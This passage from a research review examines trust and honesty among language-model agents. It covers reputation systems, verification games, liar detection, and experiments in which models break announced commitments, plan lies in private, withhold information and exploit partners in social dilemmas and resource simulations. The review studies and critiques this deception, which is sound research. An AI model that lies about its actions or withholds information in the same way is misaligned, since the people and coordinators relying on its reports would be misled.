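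The condition guarantees only that honesty lasts once nearly everyone is honest. The paper also claims that every mixed population ends up fully honest, but its numerical analysis contradicts this by finding a saddle point where about 19% of providers and 24% of buyers are honest. Some populations move toward a saddle point and stay there, and such a point usually lies on the boundary between populations that end up in different states. The general proof assumes that honest providers always have the advantage, which can't be true at the saddle point. A market that starts with few honest agents may therefore never become honest.

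Wang and colleagues tested the system with 100 agents running on GPT-5 Nano over 100 rounds. New agents equal to 10% of the population arrived each round, and agents left after more than five inactive rounds. There were seven types:

- Buyers were normal, random, or malicious raters that gave good work bad scores.
- Providers were normal, random, persistently low-quality, or frauds that began with good work and then cheated.

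The comparison systems were EigenTrust, which spreads ratings through the network; BRS, which estimates reliability with Bayesian methods; and ICFP, which uses payments to encourage truthful feedback.

| | Ev-Trust | EigenTrust | BRS | ICFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interactions: malicious raters | 3.1% | 30.4% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Share of interactions: frauds | 9.5% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 23.0% |
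| Share of interactions: low-quality providers | 14.2% | 10.1% | 15.8% | 11.8% |
| Rounds survived: normal providers | 95.8 | 77.0 | 75.2 | 58.1 |
| Rounds survived: frauds | 33.7 | 37.4 | 63.7 | 42.6 |
| Rounds survived: low-quality providers | 45.6 | 30.6 | 47.7 | 41.9 |

Ev-Trust was much better at excluding malicious raters and somewhat better at excluding frauds. EigenTrust and ICFP did better against providers of poor work. Those providers behave consistently and roughly answer the question, which may be why Ev-Trust's score, which is based on consistency and matching, doesn't exclude them. After new malicious agents equal to 30% of the population joined at round 60, Ev-Trust returned to a stable, high-quality state, while the other systems had trouble recovering accurate trust scores.

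These results show what the system can do under favourable conditions. The researchers chose parameters for which their theory predicts cooperation, and they instructed many agents in advance to be dishonest. Much of the improvement could therefore come from sorting good agents from bad ones, without any agent becoming more honest. Replacing the underlying model with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a small Llama model changed the task success rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the program's rules affect the outcome more than the models' judgement does.

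The market also rates every reply, and the rating uses none of the buyer's payoff. The earlier models' problem of receivers who stop checking when checks find little therefore can't arise. But a fluent false answer can match a question closely in meaning and meet every explicit requirement, so high scores don't establish that reports are true.

### Lock-in and norms of disclosure

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) considers people who either verify what AI systems tell them or delegate to the systems with little scrutiny. The paper is conceptual and has no simulation. It describes the choice as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone benefits if others verify, because fewer errors circulate, but each person saves effort by delegating.

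Hila describes three possible collective outcomes. In *delegation lock-in*, careful users give up verification because they can't keep pace with those who delegate. In *stratified assurance*, a lasting minority of careful users prevents this. In *high-integrity provenance*, institutions require people to disclose their use of AI and show where their claims come from.

The value of delegating, in Hila's formula for lock-in, is

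*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the level of adoption, *P* the quality of the results, *C* the effort involved and *r* the gain from doing as others do. Suppose quality falls from 1 to 0.6 as *n* rises from 0 to 1, and *C* is 0.5. With *r* = 1, the value of delegating rises from 2 to 2.2, so it becomes more attractive even as its results get worse. With *r* = 0.5, it falls to 1.7. Lock-in thus depends on how strongly users benefit from matching one another, and Hila doesn't estimate this. It also depends on what careful work is worth, which the formula leaves out.

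For small groups, Hila uses a different game, in which members do best when they follow the same norm. Suppose two members earn 3 each if both disclose and give sources, and 2 each if neither does. If only one does, the discloser earns 0 and the other earns 1. A member then does better by disclosing if they expect more than half the group to disclose. Both norms are stable, so a group will keep whichever one it already follows.

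If agents benefit from matching one another, a temporary rule can be enough to make evidence universal, whereas the small model of evidence and assertion required a permanent one. An operator could require evidence until most agents provide it and then drop the requirement. This could work in a team whose agents build on each other's logs, since an agent that left out its own log would delay the others. It is less likely to work where senders prepare evidence only for receivers that have little reason to read it.

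## Experiments on whether AI agents learn whom to trust

In the models of repeated interaction, receivers respond to a sender's record, for instance by checking less once its reports have been right for a while. Chen tested whether language models do this, with a game where each check uses up a coin.

### Checking a reliable teammate less

Four agents, called A, B, C and D, must enter a four-part password to escape from a room. Each privately receives an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. A public record shows which agents have endorsed an answer to each puzzle but hides the answers. In each round, an agent can pass, spend a coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer to enter a password made of the recorded answers. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one surviving agent dies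 at random. Agents start with four coins each, and those that escape score the coins they have left.

A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D follows a script that sets which games it answers wrongly. Nobody tells the others when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from a conflicting answer or a volunteer's death.

Some models check far more than others, regardless of who their teammates are. Chen therefore compared each model with a *memoryless* version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over to the next. In the other conditions, each agent kept a running summary of earlier games. Chen measured trust by how much less a model checks than its memoryless version does.

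The table shows how many checks the team made per game and what share of them were on D's puzzle. In the "one failure" condition, D is wrong in the first game and right in the next ten.

| Model | Checks: no memory | Checks: D reliable | Checks: one failure | Share at D: no memory | Share at D: D reliable | Share at D: one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 12% | 25% |
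| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 14% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 6% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 24% | 22% |

With a reliable D, the first four models made 58–85% fewer checks than their memoryless versions. GPT-5.4-mini made about 40% fewer, and Chen's paper contradicts itself on whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash made about as many checks with memory as without it.

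Most of the drop came from checking copies of the same model less often, rather than checking D less. Multiplying the number of checks per game by the share aimed at D suggests that GPT-5.1 checked D about 0.20 times per game without memory and 0.06 times when D was reliable. This decrease accounts for about 6% of its total drop. For Opus, it accounts for 29%, the highest of the four models. The overall drop therefore mainly reflects models learning to rely on a whole team that works well.

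D's record still affected how much some models checked. After D failed once early on, GPT-5.1, Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked much more than they did when D was always right. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as often as it did with no memory. Sonnet's total number of checks didn't change.

### After a failure

The models also differed in whom they checked after D's early failure. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated their checks on D. Opus and Sonnet directed about a quarter of their checks at D, the same share as without memory, and Chen describes them as rechecking the whole team.

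This fits Opus better than Sonnet, which made no more checks than when D was reliable. Even Opus directed twice as large a share of its checks at D as when D was reliable. When D failed in the first two games, both Claude models directed more than half of their later checks at D. They may need more evidence than GPT-5.1 before they single out a teammate.

Chen also varied the timing of two failures. The table gives the share of checks aimed at D, averaged over the games in which D was right.

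| Games in which D failed | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |

Two failures at the start left agents more suspicious than two failures spread apart, even though one of the spread failures was more recent. Chen attributes this to agents carrying their history as a short narrative, in which two failures in a row become "D is unreliable", a firmer pattern than two isolated failures usually form. This is plausible, since each agent's memory is a summary in words, but Chen didn't test it.

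Part of the difference comes from the averaging. When D fails in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games in the average come before the second failure. If Opus behaved in those three games as it did after a single failure, its share after both failures was about 43%. That is still below 53%, but the gap shrinks from 16 points to 10. For Sonnet, the same correction makes almost no difference.

Clustering also doesn't fully explain the results, because Opus aimed fewer checks at D after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures in games 1 and 5. The average for failures in games 4 and 5 includes three games played before D had failed at all, but even in the last three games of the run, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, against 55% when the failures came at the start. Three good games at the beginning seem to have protected D's reputation with Opus. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in contrast,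 remained more suspicious after a failure that broke a good record than after one at the start.

### Whether trust paid off

GPT-5.1 scored highest in every condition, from 3.80 coins per agent per game with a reliable D to 2.60 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash always scored lowest, never above 1.17. When D sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked three times as often as GPT-5.1 and volunteered half as often, and 99% of its deaths happened in rounds without a volunteer. The ranking of the models in between depended on how D behaved. With a reliable D, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 at 3.79, and Sonnet scored 3.08. After two early failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 1.92, but Sonnet fell only to 2.71.

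One objection is that the rules make hesitation dangerous. With four agents alive, each has a one-in-four chance of dying in a round without a volunteer, so entering a password that is 80% likely to be right is less risky. Rounds without a volunteer caused most deaths for every model, including 68% of GPT-5.1's. If a wrong password killed the whole team, checking more might well have been the better strategy. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the weaker models in the set, so its low scores may have causes other than distrust.

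Chen concedes much of this, limiting the score results to this game's payoffs and the other claims to the six model versions tested. Chen also notes that the puzzles are simple and that D can't react to its teammates. There were ten runs for each failure schedule and only five with a reliable D, so Chen treats comparisons between models as descriptive. The drop in checks for the four larger models is big enough to be credible despite the small samples.

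Chen also concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy. The game's results support this for cases where delay does harm, but they aren't evidence against a fixed audit rate of, say, 20%, which leaves most reports unchecked.

### Finding a liar by comparing reports

Often a receiver can't check a report directly but has several sources. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered for the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what an honest scout said. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

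The researchers compared the listener with two simple policies. One trusts everyone by averaging all the reports, and the other ignores the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. Even the second policy takes time to work. A scout that reports once per decision and lies in one report in five tells its first lie, on average, at the fifth decision, a third to a half of the way through the episode.

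Newer Claude models came closer to the second policy. In the routing task, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85% as the liar lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. The models ranked in the same order across four scenarios.

These results for current models are encouraging, but this liar was easy to catch for two reasons. The honest scouts never made mistakes, so any contradiction pointed to a lie, and the liar didn't become more careful when the listener stopped believing it. More suspicion also doesn't always help. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups went wrong because they gave too little weight to facts that only one member knew.

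### Learning from a record of past answers

A model that answers well after seeing other agents' answers may be judging their arguments and ignoring who made them. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, devised a way to test for this. They trained two small models on mathematics and coding problems, showing them the answers and reasoning of two peers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong, on the current problem and on five earlier ones. They rewarded the models only for correct final answers.

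After training, accuracy was 84–87%. The researchers then swapped the peers on the current problem, so that the peer with the perfect record was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy changed by at most about five points. The models had learned to compare arguments and paid almost no attention to the peers' records. They still relied on their peers, however, and accuracy fell to between 20% and 49% when both peers were wrong.

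To make models use the record, Zhou and colleagues split the task in two. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of its peers. It then gets the profile, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. In training, it also earns a reward for naming the most reliable peer. Without the split, adding this reward lowered one model's accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73% to 62%, because the model guessed the reliable peer from the current answers.

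In a harder test with four peers, one peer always gave the right answer and the other three gave wrong answers. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The table covers three larger models that received no extra training and saw the peers' answers but not their reasoning. The last column shows the results of repeating the swap.

| Model | Working alone | With peers' answers, no history | With a written profile | With a profile, after the swap |
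|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

This time the models relied on the record, some of them too much. With the profile, Gemini 3 Flash scored 11 points higher than it did alone while the good peer stayed good, but 39 points lower than alone when that peer turned bad. Given those figures, using the profile raises the expected score only if the chance of such a swap is below about 22%. When the profile had to name the best peer instead of describing all four, Gemini 3 Flash fell only to 66.7% after the swap. GPT-5-mini gained less from the profile, but even after the swap it did slightly better than it did alone, presumably because it kept testing its peers' answers against its own reasoning.

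This test also favoured the use of records, since three of the four peers were deliberately misleading. When the peers were ordinary models giving their best answers, the profile made much less difference to the stronger models. With 90 test questions, a difference of one or two points amounts to only one or two questions.

The history contained no answer key, so the models had to work out who had been right in the past. On MMLU-Pro, most of them named the right peer more than 90% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, larger models did so at least 85% of the time, but two small ones did so only 40–53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A receiver that can't judge a current answer will often be unable to judge past answers too.

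Crediting the wrong peer substantially reduced accuracy. Qwen 3-8B, one of the small models, answered 12 of 16 GPQA questions correctly when it had named the right peer and 8 of 24 when it hadn't (counts inferred from the published percentages). The larger models made this mistake too rarely to show whether it affected their accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash named the wrong peer only three times, and still answered two of those questions correctly.

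### Identifying a saboteur and acting on it

In negotiation experiments by Sarker and colleagues, agents soon identified a saboteur, but they made more deals only when given guidance on how to use their trust scores.

Five parties, one of them a saboteur, negotiated over five issues in twenty games of up to fifteen rounds each. A deal needed four of the five votes, and every game contained a deal that all four honest parties could accept, so they could always have outvoted the saboteur. Only their trust scores carried over from one game to the next.

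To separate the quality of the scores from how agents used them, the researchers took scores that Grok 4.1 Fast agents had formed without guidance and gave them to Grok 4.1 Fast agents with guidance. In negotiations with one hard bargainer among the honest parties, agreement rose from 36–45%, depending on how the agents had worked out their scores, to 62–66%. Letting the agents form new scores under guidance did not reliably raise agreement further.

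Some of the improvement may come from the guidance itself. Agreement was 55.5% for agents given the same guidance but random scores and 45.5% for agents given no scores, a difference that could be due to chance. When every score was fixed at the same middle value, agreement was 49%, and the real scores did clearly better than that.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at spotting the saboteur when it chose its own criteria, but guidance didn't help it. In the main set of games with two hard bargainers, about 90% of its failed games included a deal that every honest party could accept but that failed because one hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it almost never inferred that its own vote would decide the outcome because the saboteur was certain to vote no.

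The researchers focused on these two models because the others either reached a deal nearly every time without help or accepted deals worse than no deal. The gap between what a model knows and what it uses could therefore be smaller, or take a different form, in stronger models.

Models show a similar gap when they judge written sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models had to weigh several conflicting sources, one of which backed its claim with impossibly precise statistics. The models reliably recognised such fabrications when they saw them alone, but treated them as valid when combining sources. Even models that flagged the fabrication in their reasoning went on to endorse the source.

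Agents may also choose better advisers without giving better answers. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) studied a setting where peers differed mainly in the evidence they could see. Past experience changed whom agents asked, but the researchers detected no gain in accuracy.

### Friendly partners and accusations

In all these experiments the receiver had some evidence of the sender's reliability. Buyl and colleagues instead had paired models hold friendly conversations or read instructions describing a close relationship. Neither the conversations nor the instructions indicated whether the partner was usually right.

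On contested yes-or-no questions, three rounds of small talk made a model 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to change its answer after hearing its partner's argument, which was identical with and without the small talk. The models' ratings of the partner's dependability changed by between −6 and +5 points. Telling a model only that its partner was another AI raised the persuasion rate by about one point, whereas describing a mentoring relationship raised it by 20.

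The strongest negative correlation between stated trust and behaviour was −0.54, for ratings of faith in the partner and the sums invested in games with a $1,000 budget. Buyl and colleagues calculated it over 24 ways of building trust, with scores averaged over three models. The methods that raised ratings most therefore tended to raise investment least. This doesn't show that a model that expresses more trust than another will invest less.

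An agent that receives a report about a third agent has to judge both the sender and the claim. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, studied this with Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to find the wolves hidden among them. They took 1,224 messages expressing accusations or suspicions from games between language models. For each message, they gave 40 open-weight models a villager's view and asked how much the sender and the target seemed like wolves. Then they showed the models the message and asked how their beliefs had changed, on a scale from −3 (towards villager) to +3 (towards wolf).

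When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by an average of 0.94 if the accuser was really a villager and 0.96 if it was really a wolf. The researchers present this as a weakness, but a model can respond only to what it believes about the accuser. If it has wrongly concluded that a wolf is a villager, the mistake lies in that earlier conclusion, unless the accusation itself contains a clue that the accuser is a wolf.

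The results for distrusted accusers are more informative. Suppose a third of the players are wolves, a villager's accusation is right half the time, and wolves never accuse each other. If an observer is 80% sure that the accuser is a villager, the probability that the target is a wolf rises slightly, from one third to 0.4. If the observer is 20% sure, the probability falls to 0.1, so an accusation from a probable wolf should make the observer suspect the target less.

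On average, the models moved the other way, and their suspicion of the target rose by 0.14 even when they distrusted an accuser who was in fact a wolf. In the smallest models, with up to four billion parameters, it rose by 0.30. In models with at least 30 billion, it fell by 0.12 and suspicion of the accuser rose, as should happen if wolves rarely accuse wolves. Wolves sometimes accuse their partners to look honest, so the right size of the shift is uncertain.

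The experiment included none of the leading closed models. The procedure also reminded each model of its earlier belief before asking about the change, which may have anchored the answer. The experiment measured only stated beliefs. Buyl and colleagues found that stated trust and behaviour differed substantially, so the models' votes might not have matched the beliefs they stated.

### What each experiment counts as trust

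| Experiment | What the receiver knew about the sender | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Signs of errors in earlier games | Paid checks, compared with having no memory |
| Anthropic | Contradictions between sources | Accuracy of decisions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Past answers, without an answer key | Naming the best peer, and final accuracy |
| Sarker and colleagues | Scores from earlier negotiations | Ranking of the saboteur, votes and deals |
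| Buyl and colleagues | Friendly talk or a described relationship | Ratings, investments and changed answers |
| Yang, Wu and colleagues | What had happened so far in the game | Change in stated beliefs |

Only Chen counts reliance directly. Accuracy is a less direct measure, because a listener can score well by discounting the liar or because it happens to weigh the remaining reports sensibly. Zhou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity with a swap that makes the record and the truth point in opposite directions.

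In the negotiations, trust wasn't mainly about whether reports were true, because each party could calculate from its own private scores how good a deal was for it, whoever had proposed it. Knowing that a party was a saboteur still helped predict its vote. But agents also accepted fewer offers from parties they distrusted, even among offers that were better for them than no deal. That can be sensible bargaining, but it is a different skill from deciding whether to believe a report that the tests pass.

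Identifying an unreliable agent is also only part of calibrated reliance, which depends on how reliable each agent is. Most of these experiments used either one good source among bad ones or one bad source among good ones. Anthropic came closest to testing calibration, by varying how often the liar lied.

### Comparison with a Bayesian receiver

A rough benchmark for Chen's game is a receiver that counts true and false reports and uses the beta distribution to estimate how likely the next one is to be true. Suppose an agent has four coins, is ready to volunteer, and is sure of every part of the password except D's. If *p* is the probability that D's report is true, an agent that relies on D keeps four coins with probability *p* and otherwise dies with nothing. If it checks first, it keeps three coins for certain. It should therefore check D when *p* is below 0.75.

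Starting from Beta(1, 1), this agent checks D in the first two games, is indifferent in the third and relies on D from the fourth. If D fails in the first game, the agent needs six consecutive correct answers before it relies on D. If D fails in games 1 and 2, or in games 1 and 5, the estimate doesn't reach 0.75 until game 11, so the agent should check D in every game before then.

By this standard, the Claude models reacted about right to clustered failures but seem to have trusted D too much after spread-out ones. After failures in games 1 and 2, Opus and Sonnet each checked D about 1.2 times per game. After failures in games 1 and 5, Opus checked D about 0.8 times per game and Sonnet only 0.5 times.

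But this conclusion depends heavily on the starting belief. Because the puzzles are simple arithmetic, an agent might reasonably expect D to be right nine times in ten. If it starts from Beta(9, 1), two early failures lower its estimate to exactly 0.75, and one correct answer is then enough for it to rely on D again. Such an agent would hardly ever check D and would consider the Claude models too suspicious. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely checked D when they had no memory, behaved as if they started from such a belief.

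Whatever its starting belief, a receiver that only counts D's correct and incorrect answers should treat D the same in both schedules from game 6 onward, because the counts are identical. A receiver that gives more weight to recent games should be more suspicious of D after the spread failures. Opus and Sonnet did neither. A receiver that expects faults to last might read more into two failures in a row, but it should also treat a long run of correct answers as a sign that the fault is gone.

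Sarker and colleagues tried to correct such departures from the benchmark by using a formula to calculate the scores. After each game, the model counted the good and bad actions it had seen from each party, and the beta formula turned those counts into a score. In the main set of negotiations, this method ranked the saboteur last in 90–95% of assessments. When the models worked out the scores themselves, they ranked the saboteur last in 74% to 98% of assessments, and the best method for one model was the worst for the other. In 15 of 16 comparisons, though, the formula made no significant difference to deals or payoffs, which again depended more on what agents did with the scores.

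*Learning to Trust* (2025) tested programmed agents that received suggestions from an adviser of unknown quality. Agents that did not account for the adviser's quality did well with good advisers and badly with poor ones. Other agents kept a probability for each of five possible quality levels, updated these probabilities as they went, and used them directly in their decisions. They did about as well as agents that knew the true level from the start.

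*BaRe-Mem* (2026) applies the same approach to language-model agents, using a memory that estimates how reliable each source is in a given context. It learns from a history in which earlier answers have been verified as right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested models without such a history, and on hard questions the small ones often credited the wrong peer. A formula that estimated reliability from their judgments would have included the same mistakes.

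## Experiments on whether AI agents stay truthful when they meet again

The experiments on receivers mostly used scripted senders, whose honesty couldn't depend on how anyone treated them. In theory, a sender that expects to meet its receivers again stays honest if lying would damage its future credibility enough. Researchers have tested this by letting language models make promises, break them, and then face the same partners or others who have heard how they behaved.

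### Plans, announcements and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of a game. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would announce and what it intended to do. The agents then announced their actions in turn and chose their real actions in private. After seeing what everyone had done, each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 (certain to lie or defect) to 5 (reliable), and these scores appeared in its prompt when it planned the next round.

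The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six games, including these four:

- In the *Diner's Dilemma*, five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 and adds 8 to the bill, while the cheap one is worth 5 and adds 2. Ordering the expensive dish leaves a diner 3.8 better off whatever the others order. But if everyone does so, each ends up with 2, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.
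- In *Public Goods*, each agent decides how many of its five tokens to put into a shared pool. A token returns 0.3 to its contributor and 1.5 to the group as a whole.
- In *Weakest Link*, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. If the others keep a promise of high effort, an agent does best to keep it too.
- In the *Volunteer's Dilemma*, everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers, but each agent would rather leave it to someone else.

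When all five agents were copies of one model, they broke between 0% (Claude in Weakest Link) and 98.6% (Llama in a game about visiting a crowded bar) of their announcements. Across the 18 combinations of model and game, agents broke an average of 70% of announcements in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the tenth.

| Game | Model | Broken, round 1 | Broken, round 2 | Broken, round 10 | Payoff, round 1 | Payoff, round 10 |
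|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT | 90% | 97% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude | 100% | 6% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama | 96% | 99% | 98% | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Public Goods | GPT | 97% | 62% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Public Goods | Claude | 100% | 17% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Public Goods | Llama | 89% | 87% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |
| Weakest Link | GPT | 57% | 19% | 11% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
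| Weakest Link | Claude | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Weakest Link | Llama | 72% | 52% | 10% | 2.08 | 2.65 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT | 10% | 19% | 33% | −0.12 | −1.53 |

All three models went back on fewer announcements in Weakest Link than in the Diner's Dilemma. This fits cheap-talk theory, in which messages carry more information when the players' interests align.

More honest announcements didn't always come with more cooperation. Judging from the payoffs in Public Goods, Claude's average contribution rose from zero to about 2.1 tokens. GPT's announcements were at least as honest as Claude's by the last round, but it was contributing less than a tenth of a token on average. It had mostly stopped promising to contribute. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude kept ordering the expensive dish but usually admitted it.

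Some broken announcements also did no harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so its groups earned more than those of the other two models. But GPT grew more dishonest in the Volunteer's Dilemma, which left everyone worse off. Judging from the payoffs, nobody volunteered in the last round in seven or eight of the twenty runs, compared with at most three runs in the first round.

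The fall in broken announcements is only weak evidence that agents protect their credibility for future rounds. Nothing in the prompts indicated that there would be another round, let alone how many. Claude may have stopped making false promises in the Diner's Dilemma because they hadn't persuaded anyone to order the cheap dish.

### How much the prompts encouraged planned lies

Across all the single-model groups, about 79% of broken announcements were *premeditated*, meaning that the agent had already privately planned a different action from the one it then announced. In the Diner's Dilemma, the figure was above 95% for all three models. It was only 4.5% for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where an agent has good reason to change its mind after hearing who else will volunteer.

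The prompts made lying an obvious option, though they didn't tell agents to lie. They described a "strategic game", instructed each agent to maximize its outcome, and included separate questions about what it would do and what it would say. They also stressed that the plan and the final choice were private. These questions might well lead an agent to consider announcing something false when it otherwise wouldn't have.

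A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had a single round and no planning stage. The researchers assigned each model an announcement, showed it what the other players had supposedly announced, and asked for its real choice. On average, the nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, and most of their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. But a model that hasn't chosen its announcement may not treat it as a promise. The two studies also used different models, so comparing their rates doesn't show the effect of repetition.

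### Whether trust scores changed later play

*When Agents Lie* has no condition without trust scores, so it can't show that the scores changed the agents' behaviour. The scores did broadly track the agents' honesty. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's average score for its partners rose from 1.00 to 2.92 as its copies went against their announcements less often, while GPT's stayed close to 1.

The scores had little connection with what these two models ordered, since both chose the expensive dish in almost every round. Choosing it is the equilibrium of a single round, and trust scores should not change that unless agents expect a later reward for ordering the cheap dish. In Public Goods, Claude's scores rose from 1.00 to 4.19 while its contributions grew. Repeated-game theory would predict this for agents that cooperate with reliable partners, although the scores could also just record the cooperation.

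Llama's behaviour is harder to explain. In all-Llama groups playing the Diner's Dilemma, its average trust score was 1.07, yet it ordered the cheap dish almost every time. In theory, agents can sustain such cooperation if they value the future enough (here, a discount factor of at least 0.79) and would punish anyone who defects. But Llama cooperated from the first round, before it had any history or any reason to expect a second round, and it kept cooperating with partners it rated as liars.

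### Groups with models from different makers

This habit left Llama open to exploitation. The table shows average payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma when one agent joined four copies of a model from a different maker and announced first.

| Single agent | Other four | Single agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
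| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The payoffs imply that the single Llama agent ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude, whose copies almost always ordered the expensive one. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last. It gave the GPT agents trust scores averaging less than 2, so it had identified them as unreliable but did not protect itself.

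Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to Llama treating announcements as commitments and adjusting to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. In all-Llama groups, agents ordered the cheap dish even after hearing one another announce the expensive one. With four Claude agents, Llama's choices matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's choices matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. Llama may order the cheap dish fairly often, whatever the other agents announce.

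The gap also reversed in one arrangement, where two Llama agents grouped with three GPT agents each earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents did. The exploitation was strongest in the Diner's Dilemma, where one agent's restraint directly benefits the others, and much smaller in games such as Weakest Link. An operator therefore can't infer how a mixed team will behave from tests of each model with copies of itself.

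### Deception without a strategic prompt

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed the earlier protocol to test whether it was producing the planned lies. They placed copies of GPT-5.4 in a simulated world where agents gather resources. The agents had goals written as a story, could say anything or stay silent, and received no prompts about deception or strategy.

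Among agents with fully aligned goals, 28.65% of messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competing agents and 19.31% in groups with mixed goals. Competing agents also hoarded resources and sent fewer messages, so the gap between aligned and competing agents was much larger when the researchers counted deception per opportunity to communicate.

Most of the aligned agents' deception was unplanned, with about one premeditated round for every four impulsive ones. Among competing agents, the ratio was reversed. Planned deception also differed from the false promises in the repeated games. In 61–93% of premeditated rounds, agents withheld information instead of sending a deceptive message.

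The high rate of false messages among aligned agents contradicts the simplest prediction of cheap-talk theory. In the budget example, a sender with no bias can report the exact truth and have the coordinator believe it. But an agent can send a false message without intending to mislead. Language models often state things they don't know, and the impulsive false messages may include many such errors. Shi's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), describes using a log of agents' discoveries as the ground truth. Researchers can use such a log to tell that a message was wrong, but not why the agent sent it.

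False messages were also two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones. This resembles the last-round problem, in which a reputation loses its value as the end approaches. However, the settlement's supplies were running out at the same time, and the thesis links deception mainly to scarcity.

Other experiments have varied whether the prompt permits lying. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents declared what they would do next, such as whom they would attack. Permission to lie raised the share of dishonest declarations from 44% to 65%, mostly because more agents named one target and attacked another. Giving agents a memory of their neighbours barely changed these rates, although in theory a reputation is valuable because others remember it.

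The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived by default. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive but did not help them win more often.

### Whether the definitions are comparable

| Experiment | What counts as deception | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, one model per group | An action that differs from the agent's own announcement | 49% of announcements |
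| Single-round games | An action that differs from an assigned announcement | 56.6% of scenarios |
| Resource simulation, aligned goals | A message that conflicts with the log of discoveries | 28.65% of messages |
| Game with declared attacks, no permission to lie | A next move that differs from the declared intention | 44% of declarations |

These percentages can't rank the models or settings by honesty. The broken announcements in the repeated games include cases where an agent sensibly changed its mind or acted more generously than it had announced. The rate in the resource simulation may include honest errors, but it is calculated per message, so it leaves out agents that say nothing. Agents couldn't stay silent in the repeated games because each had to announce an action.

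The messages in the resource simulation are the closest to the reports a coordinator receives about code or suppliers, because they concern facts that already exist. If 28.65% of an agent's reports were false, a coordinator with the payoffs used earlier (*b* = 10, *l* = 30, *k* = 2) should check every one. It would also need more than the messages themselves to notice when an agent was withholding information.

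### Gossip about past partners

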